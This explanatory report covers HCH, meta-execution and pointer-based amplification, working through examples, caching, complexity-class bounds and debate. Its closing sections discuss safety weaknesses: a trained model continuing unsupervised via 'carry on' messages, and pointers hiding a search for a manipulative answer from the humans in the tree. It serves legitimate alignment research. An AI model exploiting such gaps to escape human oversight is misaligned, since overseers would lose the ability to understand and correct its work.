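The commands in a working program are slightly different. In *alba*, a code repository meant to make his training scheme precise, Christiano merged spawning and sending into one command, "ask". A second command sends a follow-up to an existing agent, and a third, "reflect", gives a node a pointer to itself, which it can include in a reply. Each incoming message also includes a pointer to its sender, so a node that doesn't understand its question can write back to its parent. Christiano suggested giving the first node a budget of about 10⁹ operations.

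### 351 × 5019 behind a pointer

Suppose the agent is a calculator and someone has asked it for 351 × 5019. The first node receives only the question "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?"

The node opens #2 and finds "What is #3 × #4?" This question makes sense without any background, so the node leaves the state, #1, closed. (If the input had been "Now double it", the node would have needed the state to know what "it" meant.) The node doesn't need to open #3 or #4 either. It asks a new node "What is #3 × #4?", and the rest works like the earlier multiplication, except that the numbers are behind pointers. The table uses the same labels throughout, although in *alba* the same pointer may be numbered differently in each node.

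| Node | Question received | Opens | Questions sent | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2? | #2 | What is #3 × #4? | Output 1,761,669 |
| 2 | What is #3 × #4? | #3 (351) | What is 300 × #4? What is 51 × #4? | 1,761,669 |
| 3 | What is 300 × #4? | nothing | What is 3 × #4? | 1,505,700 |
| 4 | What is 3 × #4? | #4 (5019) | none | 15,057 |
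| 5 | What is 51 × #4? | #4 (5019) | What is 50 × #4? | 255,969 |
| 6 | What is 50 × #4? | nothing | What is 5 × #4? | 250,950 |
| 7 | What is 5 × #4? | #4 (5019) | none | 25,095 |

No node sees both 351 and 5019. Node 2 splits the first number without looking at the second, and nodes 3 and 6 only append zeros to the answers they get back. The rules don't require H to work this way. Node 1 could have opened all the pointers and passed the problem on in plain text, and that would still be meta-execution. How much each node sees depends on how H chooses to work and on how finely the system has divided the input.

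The example assumes that the input is already in a convenient form, but a typed question could arrive in much smaller pieces. In Ought's illustration, the top pointer opens to "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". The first word opens to a letter and a pointer to the remaining letters. Other nodes would have to assemble the characters into words and numbers before anyone could multiply.

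### From a reply to an action

Node 1's reply is a message that a person can understand, but a program can't act on it directly. The program needs an exact string to output and the state the agent should end up in. In practice, the system therefore asks for each with a separate question, starting with "What string should the agent output?"

The answer to the first question may itself be a template, such as "the digits of #5". To turn it into a string, the program asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and so on. For each character it asks for the ASCII code, the number that stands for that character in a computer. The code for "1" is 49. But a node could express 49 as a template too, so the program asks whether the number is zero and, if not, whether it is even or odd. It can then ask for half the number, rounded down, and repeat. Starting from 49, the halves are 24,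 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0, so reading the number takes seven questions about zero and six about even or odd.

Under Christiano's rule, the program repeats a yes/no question if a node replies with anything other than "yes" or "no". The program only has to recognise those two words, because the nodes do all the interpreting of language.

Reading out the output this way is slow, taking 162 questions for an answer that seven nodes produced. The output 1761669 has seven characters, and the codes for the digits all lie between 48 and 57, so each character takes 13 two-way questions, or 91 in all. The program must also check eight times whether the string has ended, and it needs another 63 questions to get the characters, remaining strings, codes and halves. The total grows with the length of the output, regardless of how hard the problem was, so it matters less for a task that needs a million nodes and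 ends in one sentence. A practical system could instead let H type the string.

A state is a message, so the system can store whatever message the node returns as the new state, without parsing it. For example, the node might return "the state of an agent that was in state #1, received #2 and output #5". This new state still contains the old state, #1, although no node opened it during the run. If the user then types "Now double it", the system starts a fresh tree with the new state and the new input. A node in that tree can open the state and find the earlier product.

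Ought describes nearly the same arrangement as a way for the system to talk to a user. The top-level question becomes which message to send next, given a transcript of the dialogue and the current state, and the system reruns the whole computation after each message. The system doesn't need a special pointer to the user that no node can copy, because only the top level talks to the user. Rerunning everything repeats a lot of work, so Ought suggests keeping the old tree, tracking which parts depended on the transcript, and redoing only those.

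### What Meta(HCH(A, n)) means

Christiano implements meta-execution as the expression Meta(HCH(A, n)). A is the agent that chooses the operations, or H if a person does this. HCH(A, n) is the question-answering tree made from copies of A and limited to n operations. Meta passes the opening question to this tree and parses the reply, so the result is again an agent.

In the *alba* code, an agent is defined by one method, "act", which takes an observation and returns an action and a new agent. The new agent is the old one plus whatever it now remembers. A human at a keyboard fits this definition, since the program shows the person some text and the person types a command.

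The code also suggests a practical reason for the outer step. HCH(A) takes and returns messages containing pointers, whereas the person, A, takes and returns plain strings, so HCH(A) can't take A's place. Meta converts the messages back to strings, which allows the construction to be repeated as Meta(HCH(Meta(HCH(A)))). In this larger system, every command that an inner copy of A used to type now comes from a separate tree.

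Ought explains indirection by starting with any mechanism Mᴴ that makes calls to H, such as a tree with pointers. Each call shows H some context, for example a question and the answers received so far, and H chooses an action, such as a subquestion to ask. Meta-execution replaces H with a substitute X. When the mechanism needs an action from X, it puts the context behind a pointer and sends Mᴴ the new task "What action should we take in context #1?" X then takes the actions that Mᴴ returns. The result is M built on agents that are themselves M built on H, which Ought writes as M with Mᴴ as its superscript.

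In the multiplication example, the top of the outer tree still receives "What is 351 × 5019?" and still sends out "What is 300 × 5019?", but the decision to send that question now comes from a separate inner tree instead of a single H. The inner tree is given the situation "a node has this question and has asked nothing yet" and returns the answer that asking for 300 × 5019 would be a good move. Another inner tree decides what to do once the first answer is in. People still make the lowest-level choices, but they now choose steps in the reasoning about what step the outer tree should take.

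Christiano and Ought therefore draw the boundary of meta-execution in slightly different places. Ought's X corresponds to Meta(HCH(H)), the system in the seven-node run above. Ought then builds a second tree out of copies of X and gives that tree the user's question directly. One round of Christiano's procedure produces X. Two rounds produce a system much like Ought's, except that its outermost question is also about what an agent should do. Saying that a system "uses meta-execution" leaves open how many layers it has, and the computation required depends heavily on that number.

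Ought compares indirection with reflection, its term for letting nodes study the computation so far. A group using reflection examines its work afterwards, while one using meta-execution plans each step in advance.

### The same system without indirection

If we delete node 1 from the table and give "What is #3 × #4?" to node 2, we get the version without indirection. Nodes 2 to 7 work exactly as before. If whoever asked the question accepts a message as an answer, we can remove the parsing too.

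This matches Donovan's guess about the version without indirection. Donovan added that, in a training scheme, the starting question would presumably come from the range of questions the trained system is supposed to answer well. Donovan also wondered whether HCH with annotated functional programming makes the system more capable, while indirection mainly makes it more secure.

One of Ought's arguments for indirection is about security. If seeing a whole input would make H malfunction, the group may be able to analyse it in pieces. Indirection also lets a tree that answers questions handle situations in which nobody has asked one. For example, an agent that is booking a train ticket might receive a web page saying that the seat has gone. The agent has to do something and remember what it did. "What should the agent do next?" turns any such situation into a question that the tree can answer.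 A system that only answers questions gets little of this benefit, so the case for indirection then rests on security and on the reuse of steps.

### Steps that work for any input

Caching can reuse a step that H chose without opening a pointer, as in the search for the largest number. Sometimes it can capture a whole procedure this way, as in Ought's example of finding the length of a list. A node with a list #1 asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the node replies 0. If not, the node asks for the list without its first element, then for the length of that shorter list, then for one more than that length, and replies with the result.

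This procedure has six distinct decisions: the question about emptiness, the reply of 0, and the four steps for a list that isn't empty. For a list of 1,000 elements, the nodes that run it make 5,002 decisions, five for each element and two at the end. H has to make only six of them, and those six also cover every other list. Other nodes still have to check whether a list is empty, remove an element and add 1. H has in effect written a small program by working through examples.

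In the multiplication example, the seven nodes made 18 decisions, counting each look, question and reply as one. If the next input is 351 × 87, the system can reuse only nine of them, including node 1's decision to open the input and node 2's decision to ask for 300 × #4. It can't reuse node 2's decision to ask for 51 × #4, because node 2 made that decision after seeing the answer 1,505,700, and the new answer will be different. Node 2 would make the same decision after either answer, but the system has no way to detect this.

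Hiding more information from nodes would make more of their decisions reusable. In Ought's *Patchwork*, a test program for HCH with pointers, answers arrive closed, and a node opens them only if it needs to. Node 2 could then ask its second question before seeing the answer to its first, and that decision would become reusable. A node can even put an answer into a new question before the answer exists. But if the answer turns out to be a failure, another node receives something like "What is 7 × [I can't answer that question]?"

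Only two of the nine reusable decisions belong to node 1, the node that indirection added. The other seven would be reusable without indirection, so in this example most of the benefit comes from data pointers. Indirection extends the benefit to the whole task and the agent's state, since both start out behind pointers. Indirection helps more when many unrelated tasks start the same way, such as by checking what kind of request has arrived.

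Different tasks can similarly share subquestions. *Universality and security amplification*, another of Christiano's posts, points out that "when did [a] happen?" could come up both in deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression and in deciding whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. A node that receives the question can't tell which task its parent was working on, and the same method of finding the date can serve both.

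All this reuse relies on H making the same choice every time the visible text is the same. Ought built Patchwork on this assumption. Real people are less consistent, so a saved choice is one sample of what H might have done. Budgets can also prevent reuse. If the visible budget is 900 calls at one node and 870 at another, the program treats the two situations as different and asks H about both. Patchwork has no budgets, but Ought suggests showing them only to the nearest power of ten, so that both nodes would show 1,000, or putting the budget behind a pointer as well.

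The system will also repeat a saved mistake for every input that looks the same from outside. In *dwimmer*, a user who sees a bad result can remove the stored rule that produced it and supply a better command. The remedy Christiano describes for *alba* is to delete everything the program has memorised and start again.

### What the extra level costs

Indirection seems to add little work in the seven-node run. The version without it takes 15 decisions, so node 1 adds only three, plus the parsing. Indirection adds much more work in Ought's two-level system, where every decision in the outer tree requires an inner tree.

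Take the original six-node multiplication with all the numbers in plain text. Its nodes send five questions and six replies, which makes 11 decisions. Now suppose that an inner tree makes each of these, and that every inner tree is as small as possible, a single node. This node receives "What action should we take in context #1?" and does the following:

1. It opens #1 and sees "a node that received question #2 and has so far got answers #3".
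2. It opens #2 and sees, for example, "What is 351 × 5019?"
3. It opens #3 and sees that there are no answers yet.
4. It replies that the outer node should ask for 300 × 5019.

Each outer decision now takes four decisions by H, so the multiplication takes 44 instead of 11. Caching reduces the number. The first two decisions are the same every time, so H makes each of them once. The third depends only on the question, so H makes it once for each of the six questions. The fourth, the reply, is different every time, so H makes it 11 times. The total is 1 + 1 + 6 + 11 = 19 decisions, which is still more than the original 11.

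Even this is a minimum, because the inner node reads the whole question at once. If it worked through the question in small pieces, as the security argument requires, each inner tree would need many nodes, and parsing the replies would add more. If a task takes d decisions and each of those takes m decisions one level down, two levels take d × m decisions and three take d × m². With m at its minimum of 4, the multiplication takes 176 decisions at three levels, before caching.

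Christiano's plan therefore adds a distillation step after each round of meta-execution, rather than stacking the levels directly. If distillation works, each outer decision takes one call to the distilled model, and the multiplier is back to 11.

Indirection can also make the system lose abilities that H has. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, gave the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what English comes to mind. If the sentence is behind a pointer and no node reads all of it, no node can use this ability, and the translation gets worse. *Universality and security amplification* accepts this consequence. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary.

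Christiano proposed to keep breaking tasks down anyway. He thought the loss might be acceptable if the agent could learn to use outside information well, including what human experts know. For the French sentence, the agent could find a translator, who would then read the whole sentence.

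## How much more can each version compute?

How much French the group loses depends on who H is, so we need a simpler H to compare the versions as models of computation. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* models H as any procedure that runs reasonably fast. HCH can then solve exactly the problems that take at most exponential time if every node has to read its messages in full. With pointers, it can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all. This difference comes entirely from the limit on how much one node can read.

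### Four classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the questions get longer. A problem is a whole family of questions, such as whether the first player can win from a given Go position on a board of any size, and n is the length of the question. Theorists measure time and memory on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells that each hold one symbol. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its head is on one cell. At each step, a table of rules uses the state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write in that cell, which state comes next, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. The machine stops when it reaches an accept state (yes) or a reject state (no).

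Four classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that some machine solves in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some machine solves using a polynomial number of cells, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.
- EXP contains the problems that some machine solves in at most exponentially many steps, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. Go on boards of any size, without the turn limit, is among the hardest problems in this class.
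- R contains the decidable problems. Some machine always stops with the right answer, but there is no limit on how long it takes.

Each class contains the ones above it. PSPACE fits inside EXP because a machine with polynomially many cells has at most exponentially many configurations, meaning combinations of state, head position and tape contents. A machine that returned to an earlier configuration would loop forever, so one that stops must do so within exponentially many steps. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes this containment as "widely believed to be strict". EXP provably contains problems outside P, and R contains problems outside EXP, such as deciding which statements about adding whole numbers are true. The best-known problem outside R is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

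### Replacing the person with a procedure

Hubinger assumed that H, working alone, can solve any problem in P but nothing harder. H can consult the trained model M, which has unlimited time and memory, and only H's own work counts towards H's time. An optimal M satisfies the fixed-point equation for HCH, M(q) = H(q, M), where H(q, M) is H's answer to q after consulting M. A training proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which every optimal M answers every instance correctly. Plain imitation of H accesses only P, because M then copies H working alone.

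This definition requires only that an optimal model would get the answer right, even if H can't check M's answer. H can also use a different strategy for each problem, with the rules of a machine that solves it built in. The theorems therefore assume that somebody already has a method, and show that many small steps by H can carry it out. A commenter on the post illustrated this limitation with a machine that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The machine runs in constant time, but it is no use to anyone who doesn't already have the proof.

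H doesn't need a new table of rules for every problem, though. *On the Complexity of Recurrence Evaluation* (2026) uses the fact that a single problem can be as hard as any other in its class. For one suitably chosen machine, deciding whether it accepts a given input within a given amount of space is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. EXP has a similar problem with a limit on time. H could learn the rules of one such machine, provided that the asker first translates each question into one about that machine.

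Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so each version can solve at least the problems in the stated class and possibly more. His original post put the bound for weak HCH at PSPACE. A commenter then sketched a proof that it reaches EXP, and Hubinger agreed that he had understated the bound and published his own proof on 22 July 2020. The original post also proved a bound of R for strong HCH, by which he means weak HCH with data pointers.

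### Passing on the whole tape

A small machine that checks whether a row of 1s has even length is enough to illustrate all the proofs. It starts in the state "even" with its head on the first 1. Whenever it reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves right and switches between "even" and "odd". When it reads a blank, it accepts if the state is "even" and rejects if it is "odd". On the input 11, it takes two steps to cross the 1s and a third to accept.

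In Hubinger's PSPACE proof, each node receives the machine's whole configuration and carries out one step. The first of these nodes receives "state even, tape 11, head on the first symbol". It asks a new node about "state odd, tape 01, head on the second symbol" and returns that node's answer. The third node sees the machine accept and returns "yes", which the earlier nodes pass back up. Counting the node that received the original question, this takes four nodes. Each question is one step closer to the end of the computation, so the chain of questions must end and the fixed point gives only one answer.

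This is the relay of workers that Ought calls iteration, with the tape as the notes. It can solve any problem in PSPACE, because a tape of polynomial length fits in a message that H has time to copy, but it can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Yang and colleagues proved that a language model working in a single context (the limited amount of text it can read at once) can't solve problems that need more memory than the context holds, however it summarises or deletes old text. To solve those problems, the model has to call itself on subproblems, several levels deep.

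### Asking about one cell at a time

A problem in EXP may need a tape that is far too long for any message. For an input of 100 symbols, the machine might run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and use nearly as many cells. In the EXP proof, no node ever receives the tape. Let p be the original question. Nodes can ask two further kinds of question:

- p:i asks which state the machine is in after i steps, and which symbol is under the head.
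- p:i:j asks which symbol is j cells to the right of the head after i steps. A negative j means cells to the left.

H answers them as follows:

1. Given p, H works out a number of steps f by which the machine must have stopped, asks p:f, and answers yes or no according to the state. A machine that has stopped stays in its final state, so f can be too large but not too small.
2. Given p:0 or p:0:j, H reads the answer off the input.
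3. Given p:i, H asks p:i−1, p:i−1:−1 and p:i−1:1. The answer to p:i−1 tells H which rule applies, which gives the new state and the direction of the head. If the head moves left or right, the symbol now under it is the one that was next to it. If it stays, the symbol is the one the machine has just written.
4. Given p:i:j, H asks p:i−1 and finds out how far the head moves at step i. Call this h, which is −1, 0 or 1. A cell that is j places from the new head position was j + h places from the old one. If j + h is 0, the machine has just written in that cell, and the rule gives the symbol. Otherwise the cell hasn't changed, and H asks p:i−1:j+h.

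(As Hubinger wrote it, the tape starts blank, and a cell that the head has just left keeps its old symbol. The version here corrects both slips.)

For the input 11, the main questions look like this:

| Question | Questions sent | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| p | p:3 | yes |
| p:3 | p:2, p:2:−1, p:2:1 | accept, blank |
| p:2 | p:1, p:1:−1, p:1:1 | even, blank |
| p:1:1 | p:0, p:0:2 | blank |
| p:1:−1 | p:0 | 0 |
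| p:1 | p:0, p:0:−1, p:0:1 | odd, 1 |
| p:0 | none | even, 1 |

The messages stay short because even a very large step number has few digits. In a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the last step's number has 31 decimal digits. In general, if the run takes 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p, each step number has at most polynomially many binary digits. The position j also stays short, because it starts at 1 or −1 and changes by at most 1 each time the step number goes down by 1, so it can't outgrow the number of steps. Each node does a small, fixed amount of work with these numbers, and the questions are well-founded because i always gets smaller.

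Yang and colleagues give a cleaner form of this proof that counts positions from the start of the tape. Their models have a "call" command, which starts a new copy of the model with an empty context and one subproblem, and a "return" command, which sends back only the answer. This makes the system essentially weak HCH. They sketch how a fixed-size transformer (the standard design for language models) could do each node's work. Each context has to hold only the input and a few numbers whose length grows with the logarithm of the running time.

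### The number of nodes

Short messages lead to repeated work, because different nodes ask about the same moment. The tree for the input 11 has 25 nodes but only 14 different questions.

The waste grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. Let A(i) be the number of nodes needed to answer p:i. The node answering p:i asks p:i−1, which takes A(i−1) nodes, and also asks about two neighbouring cells at step i−1. Each of those two questions leads to p:i−2, because H has to know how the head moved. So A(i) is more than A(i−1) + 2A(i−2). If A(i−1) is at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ and A(i−2) is at least 2ⁱ⁻², then A(i) is more than 2ⁱ⁻¹ + 2·2ⁱ⁻² = 2ⁱ. Since A(0) = 1 and A(1) = 4, A(i) is at least 2ⁱ for every i.

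Simulating 20 steps therefore takes at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) nodes. For the even-or-odd machine on a long row of 1s, answering p:20 takes 23,671,646 nodes. Those nodes receive only 251 different questions, so caching would reduce the work by a factor of more than 90,000. Yang and colleagues put the number of calls in their version at up to about 4ᵀ for a run of T steps. When T is exponential in n, the number of calls is doubly exponential in n, and caching reduces it to exponential.

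### How pointers remove the limit

Hubinger's proof for strong HCH uses the relay again, with the tape stored behind two pointers, one for the part left of the head and one for the part right of it. Opening either one gives the nearest symbol and a pointer to the rest. After the first step on 11, a node receives "state odd, symbol 1, left side #1, right side #2". The rule is to write a 0, move right and switch to "even". H creates a new left side, "0, followed by #1", then opens #2 and finds that the next symbol is a blank. It sends "state even, symbol blank" to the next node, with pointers to the new left side and to the rest of #2 after the blank.

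H handles only a couple of symbols at each step, however long the tape has become. The rest of its work is copying p, which takes time proportional to n. The tape therefore no longer has to be short, and the relay works for any machine that eventually stops, so strong HCH accesses R.

Agent pointers alone would also be enough, because a chain of agents can store the tape. All the pointer versions defined earlier can therefore run any computer program, as Ought argued for data pointers. In each version, H needs only to be able to look up a rule and fill in a template.

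| Strategy | What a message has to hold | Which problems it covers | Nodes for a run of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay in plain text (weak HCH) | The whole tape | PSPACE | 21 |
| One cell at a time (weak HCH) | A step number and a position | EXP | At least 1,048,576, without caching |
| Relay with pointers | A state, a symbol and two pointers | R | 21 |

For most practical purposes, the last column matters more than the one before it. Few people need to solve a problem that is in R but outside EXP, but many ordinary computations need more memory than one person can read. On these, weak HCH has to reconstruct the earlier contents of memory one cell at a time, while a system with pointers can continue without doing so.

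### Where the ceilings are

Hubinger proved only lower bounds on what each version can compute. The upper bounds below are original to this report, though the first two adapt proofs that Yang and colleagues gave for language models.

If both the depth of the tree and the length of every message are polynomial in n, weak HCH can't solve anything outside PSPACE. A single computer can work through the tree one branch at a time, erasing its notes on each branch once it has the answer, so it only has to store notes for the nodes between the top and the one it is working on. If the tree is 50 levels deep and each node's notes take up at most 10,000 characters, the computer never needs to store more than 500,000 characters, even if every node asks ten questions and the tree has more than 10⁴⁹ nodes. This would take far too long in practice, but PSPACE limits only memory.

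Trees of this depth can also solve everything in PSPACE. The relay is too deep because it adds a level for every step, but H can instead keep splitting the run in half. To find the configuration after 1,048,576 steps, a node asks a second node for the configuration after the first 524,288, then gives that to a third node and asks it to run the remaining steps. After 20 halvings, each node at the bottom of the tree has a single step to do. Weak HCH with polynomial depth therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.

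Now let the depth be unlimited but keep the messages polynomial. There are only exponentially many different messages of this length, so a computer can make a table with a row for every possible question. It starts with all the answers missing. It then goes through the table again and again, running H on each question and looking up the subquestions in the table. If all the answers H needs are there, the computer fills in the row. Every pass fills at least one new row until no more can be filled, so there can't be many more passes than rows. If questions were strings of at most 10 binary digits, the table would have 2,047 rows, and about four million runs of H would complete it. For questions of polynomial length, the total is exponential. Weak HCH therefore can't solve anything outside EXP and, by Hubinger's proof, it solves everything inside. (This assumes well-founded questions. Rows that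 depend on each other in a circle stay empty.)

Pointers make such a difference because they make a complete table impossible. The short text "State odd, symbol 1, left side #1, right side #2" can stand for any of infinitely many tapes, and the table would need a row for each.

Finally, suppose messages can grow freely. Hubinger measured H's time against n, the length of the original question. If H instead gets time in proportion to the length of the message it receives, each node can copy the whole tape, add a cell if necessary and pass it on. The plain-text relay then works for every machine that stops, and weak HCH reaches R without pointers. So the whole difference between EXP and R comes from assuming that the amount a node can read does not grow as the task unfolds. This assumption is reasonable for a person with an hour, or for a language model with a fixed context.

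If every path of questions ends, the pointer versions can't compute anything beyond R, because an ordinary program can run the whole tree. The fixed-point equation on its own can go beyond R. Suppose H has to say how many steps a program has left, and answers with one more than M's answer for the next configuration, or "never" if M's answer is "never". For a program that runs forever, "never" is the only consistent answer, because a finite count would have to fall by 1 at every step without ever reaching 0. An optimal M, as Hubinger defined it, would therefore solve the halting problem. No finite tree would do so, because adding a level only raises the count by 1. This is a good reason to think of HCH as the limit of deeper and deeper trees, and to be wary of results about optimal models whose questions go on forever.

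### What these classes mean for training

The EXP proof needs a tree as deep as the computation is long. Each round of idealised training adds only one level, so a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. A cleverer strategy probably can't avoid this in general, because if trees of polynomial depth could solve every problem in EXP, then EXP would equal PSPACE.

A system trained for a fixed number of rounds is much weaker. Each node does a polynomial amount of work and asks at most polynomially many questions, so after ten rounds the whole ten-level tree is still polynomial in size. One computer could run it in polynomial time, with or without pointers. In this idealisation, a system trained for ten rounds can therefore solve only problems in P, whichever version of HCH it approximates. It may still be far more useful than H alone, but complexity classes don't measure that difference.

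They also leave out what may be the main practical benefit of pointers, which is access to inputs too long for H to read. Hubinger's set-up assumes that H can always read the original question in full, which isn't true of the list of a million house prices. Yang and colleagues note the same limit in their model. If the answer is somewhere in a long text, recursion helps only once the model has a way to reach the relevant part. Finding the highest price is an easy problem in P, but weak HCH can't start on it without data pointers.

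### The comparison with debate

Hubinger took the method from Irving and colleagues, who used it to study debate, where two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge and each tries to win. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a polynomial-time procedure. This judge can solve the problems in P alone, and can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by checking a solution that one system proposes. If two systems take turns for a polynomial number of moves and both play perfectly, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE.

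One of their examples is counting the primes up to some large number. Alice, the first debater, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. An HCH tree could split the range the same way, but it would have to follow both halves every time and visit every number. A debate follows only one path, because the debaters can already see the whole tree and choose the path that settles their dispute.

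Irving and colleagues expected debate and amplification to be about equally powerful, since PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length, which match debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which matches amplification. Hubinger's later result is consistent with this, since he reached EXP by letting the depth become exponential. Irving and colleagues also noted that debate can do more than amplification with a shallow tree. If the judge can compare two holiday destinations, a two-step debate finds the best of any number. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. An amplification tree needs more levels as the list gets longer.

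Debate also takes less of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by inspecting a number of transcript bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. In HCH, H has to do some work at every node, which is practical only if a model is trained to stand in for H.

However, a method in a higher complexity class doesn't necessarily work better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions that letting debaters cross-examine each other raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains EXP. It also reports that when the debaters have no information the judge lacks, debate doesn't significantly outperform simply asking the judge, a weak language model.

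### Can any physical machine do this?

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader argued that the theorems undermine the safety arguments for recursive methods such as HCH and debate. These methods would solve problems outside P if training reached the optimum. We can't build machines that solve such problems, so we can't build systems that reach the optimum. But the safety arguments are about optimal systems, so they don't apply to the systems we can build. The reader noted that this reasoning assumes P does not contain PSPACE.

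Taken literally, the first premise is false. Another commenter pointed out that any laptop can run an exponential-time program, though it takes too long on large inputs. Others thought the literal reading was a mistake. One of them could solve any case of a famously hard logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem needs grow with its input, but a person also has limited time and patience. P is therefore not an exact description of what a human can do, and the results about HCH shouldn't be read as exact predictions either.

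Hubinger replied that the proofs' practical meaning was open to question, but that one could reasonably treat them as "something like analogies" that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory. He broadly agreed with the reader that arguments about the optimum don't automatically carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news, because researchers could look for guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Irving and colleagues similarly hadn't expected practical training with debate to reach all of PSPACE. They took their theorem to mean that the human's feedback need not be what limits the system.

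The analogy is weaker for HCH than for debate. As one commenter observed, the debate proof relies on narrowing a disagreement, which is also how people hope real debates will work. Hubinger's proofs have H simulate a Turing machine, which nobody expects a useful system to do. They show that short messages don't stop weak HCH from doing long computations, and that pointers remove the need to reconstruct the tape. They don't show whether an H who knows no calculus could work out how to design a rocket, because no one can give that H a table of rules for doing it.

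### Whether indirection adds power

If every path of questions ends, meta-execution can't solve any problems beyond those that strong HCH with data pointers can solve. The pointer versions can already solve every problem in R, and adding indirection to a finite tree produces a bigger finite tree, which an ordinary program can still run. Meta-execution can also solve everything that strong HCH with data pointers can, because the top node can pass the question on, as node 1 did for 351 × 5019.

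When each node can read only a limited amount and has no pointers to unlimited data, organising the nodes more cleverly doesn't raise the limit on what the system can solve. Yang and colleagues proved this for systems in which a fixed program around the model can rewrite prompts, call tools and decide when to start new copies. If each copy has the same limit on what it can hold, and the tools are not too powerful themselves, the system still can't solve problems that need more than exponential time. An extra layer built around the question "What should the agent do next?" is one such program.

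This fits Donovan's guess that indirection is not the main source of capability, since by this measure pointers account for the whole increase in power. But the measure assumes that H always follows the best available strategy and never makes a mistake, so it can't reflect the security benefit that indirection is supposed to provide.

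## Do the additions weaken the case for safety?

The usual argument that HCH is safe assumes that H means well and reasons in ways other people can follow. Each H does only a small, bounded piece of work, and proponents hope that an answer built from such pieces will be as trustworthy as the people who made them. Follow-up messages change how long one line of thought can run, while pointers and indirection change how much of the task each H sees, so the two kinds of addition could weaken different parts of the argument.

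### Letting the same model think on

The commenter who described subtrees with lasting IDs did so in order to raise an objection to them. The objection is about training, where H consults the current model, A, and the next model learns from the result. It goes roughly like this:

1. After enough rounds, A is better than H at most tasks.
2. If H can put only one question to each copy of A, H improves on A by splitting the task, so H's judgement about how to split it shapes the result.
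3. If H can return to the same copy, H can send it the whole task and then keep replying "carry on". A may well organise its own work better than H would.
4. The next model then learns to imitate A after a long think, and H has contributed almost nothing.
5. The top level was the only place where a person actually split a task. Further down, the splitting is implicit, in that A imitates an earlier H who did it. If H stops splitting tasks at the top, the whole scheme stops relying on it.

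That leaves one model supervising its successor, with more time to think than the successor has. The commenter accepted that this might work, but it would need its own safety argument, because nobody would be breaking tasks into parts that H can judge.

The argument is much weaker for HCH itself than for a trained system. In the ideal, A is stronger than H only because it can draw on more copies of H. If the top H hands over the whole task, the H below faces the same choice about whether to split it, and some H eventually has to do the work. Suppose every H just sends "carry on" ten times to a single agent. In the idealised training sequence, M₁ is H working alone, and each message to it produces another hour of H's work. One message to M₂ then produces ten hours of one person's work, and one message to M₃ produces a hundred. By M₇ it is a million hours, so the tree is equivalent to one person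 working for 114 years without a break and remembering the earlier work throughout.

H still does all the thinking in that century, but the collapse removes the bound on how long any one H works, and that bound was part of the safety argument. We know from experience how people behave after an hour's work on a problem, but nobody knows what a hundred years of uninterrupted thought would do to a person's judgement or values.

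The objection is stronger when A is a trained model, because A only approximates the people it imitates and may do well for reasons that H can't follow. By the thousandth "carry on", the conversation may be unlike anything in A's training, and small errors could build up in a memory that no one else reads.

Weak HCH doesn't completely rule this out, because H can write "here is the task and here are my notes, please carry on", though the notes have to be short enough for a new H to read and question within the hour. Ought's human workers keep this safeguard even with follow-up messages, but a digital H restarted from a saved state loses it.

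The commenter's remedy was to tell H not to do it. The commenter also noted that if follow-up messages make the system more capable but less secure, strong HCH isn't simply an improvement on weak HCH. One possible compromise would let H question an agent about work it has already done, but require a new agent for any new work. P could still ask how an agent got 1,761,669 or which helper read page 212, but couldn't give an agent a bigger budget and tell it to continue.

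### Telling people not to run programs

Hubinger has defended training a model to imitate HCH, arguing that we know perfect training would produce a tree of people, whereas nobody knows what perfect play in debate looks like. If training instead rewards answers that people approve of, the tree is made of models that search for whatever wins approval. He wrote that "HCH is just a bunch of humans after all" and thought the case for trusting it was strong, provided we can instruct the humans not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines.

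He needs the proviso because well-meaning people can carry out a computation that none of them understands. For example, they could search billions of possible answers for the one a reader would rate most highly, and that answer might be a skilful piece of manipulation. The people would only be looking up rules in a table, so their good intentions would not affect which answer the search returned.

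Weak HCH can run such a computation too, but pointers make it less work to run and harder to notice. When weak HCH passes the whole tape along in plain text, every node sees it and might recognise what the computation is for. With pointers, a node sees only a state, a symbol and two closed pointers, which look much the same whether the machine is checking the length of a row of 1s or searching for a persuasive lie.

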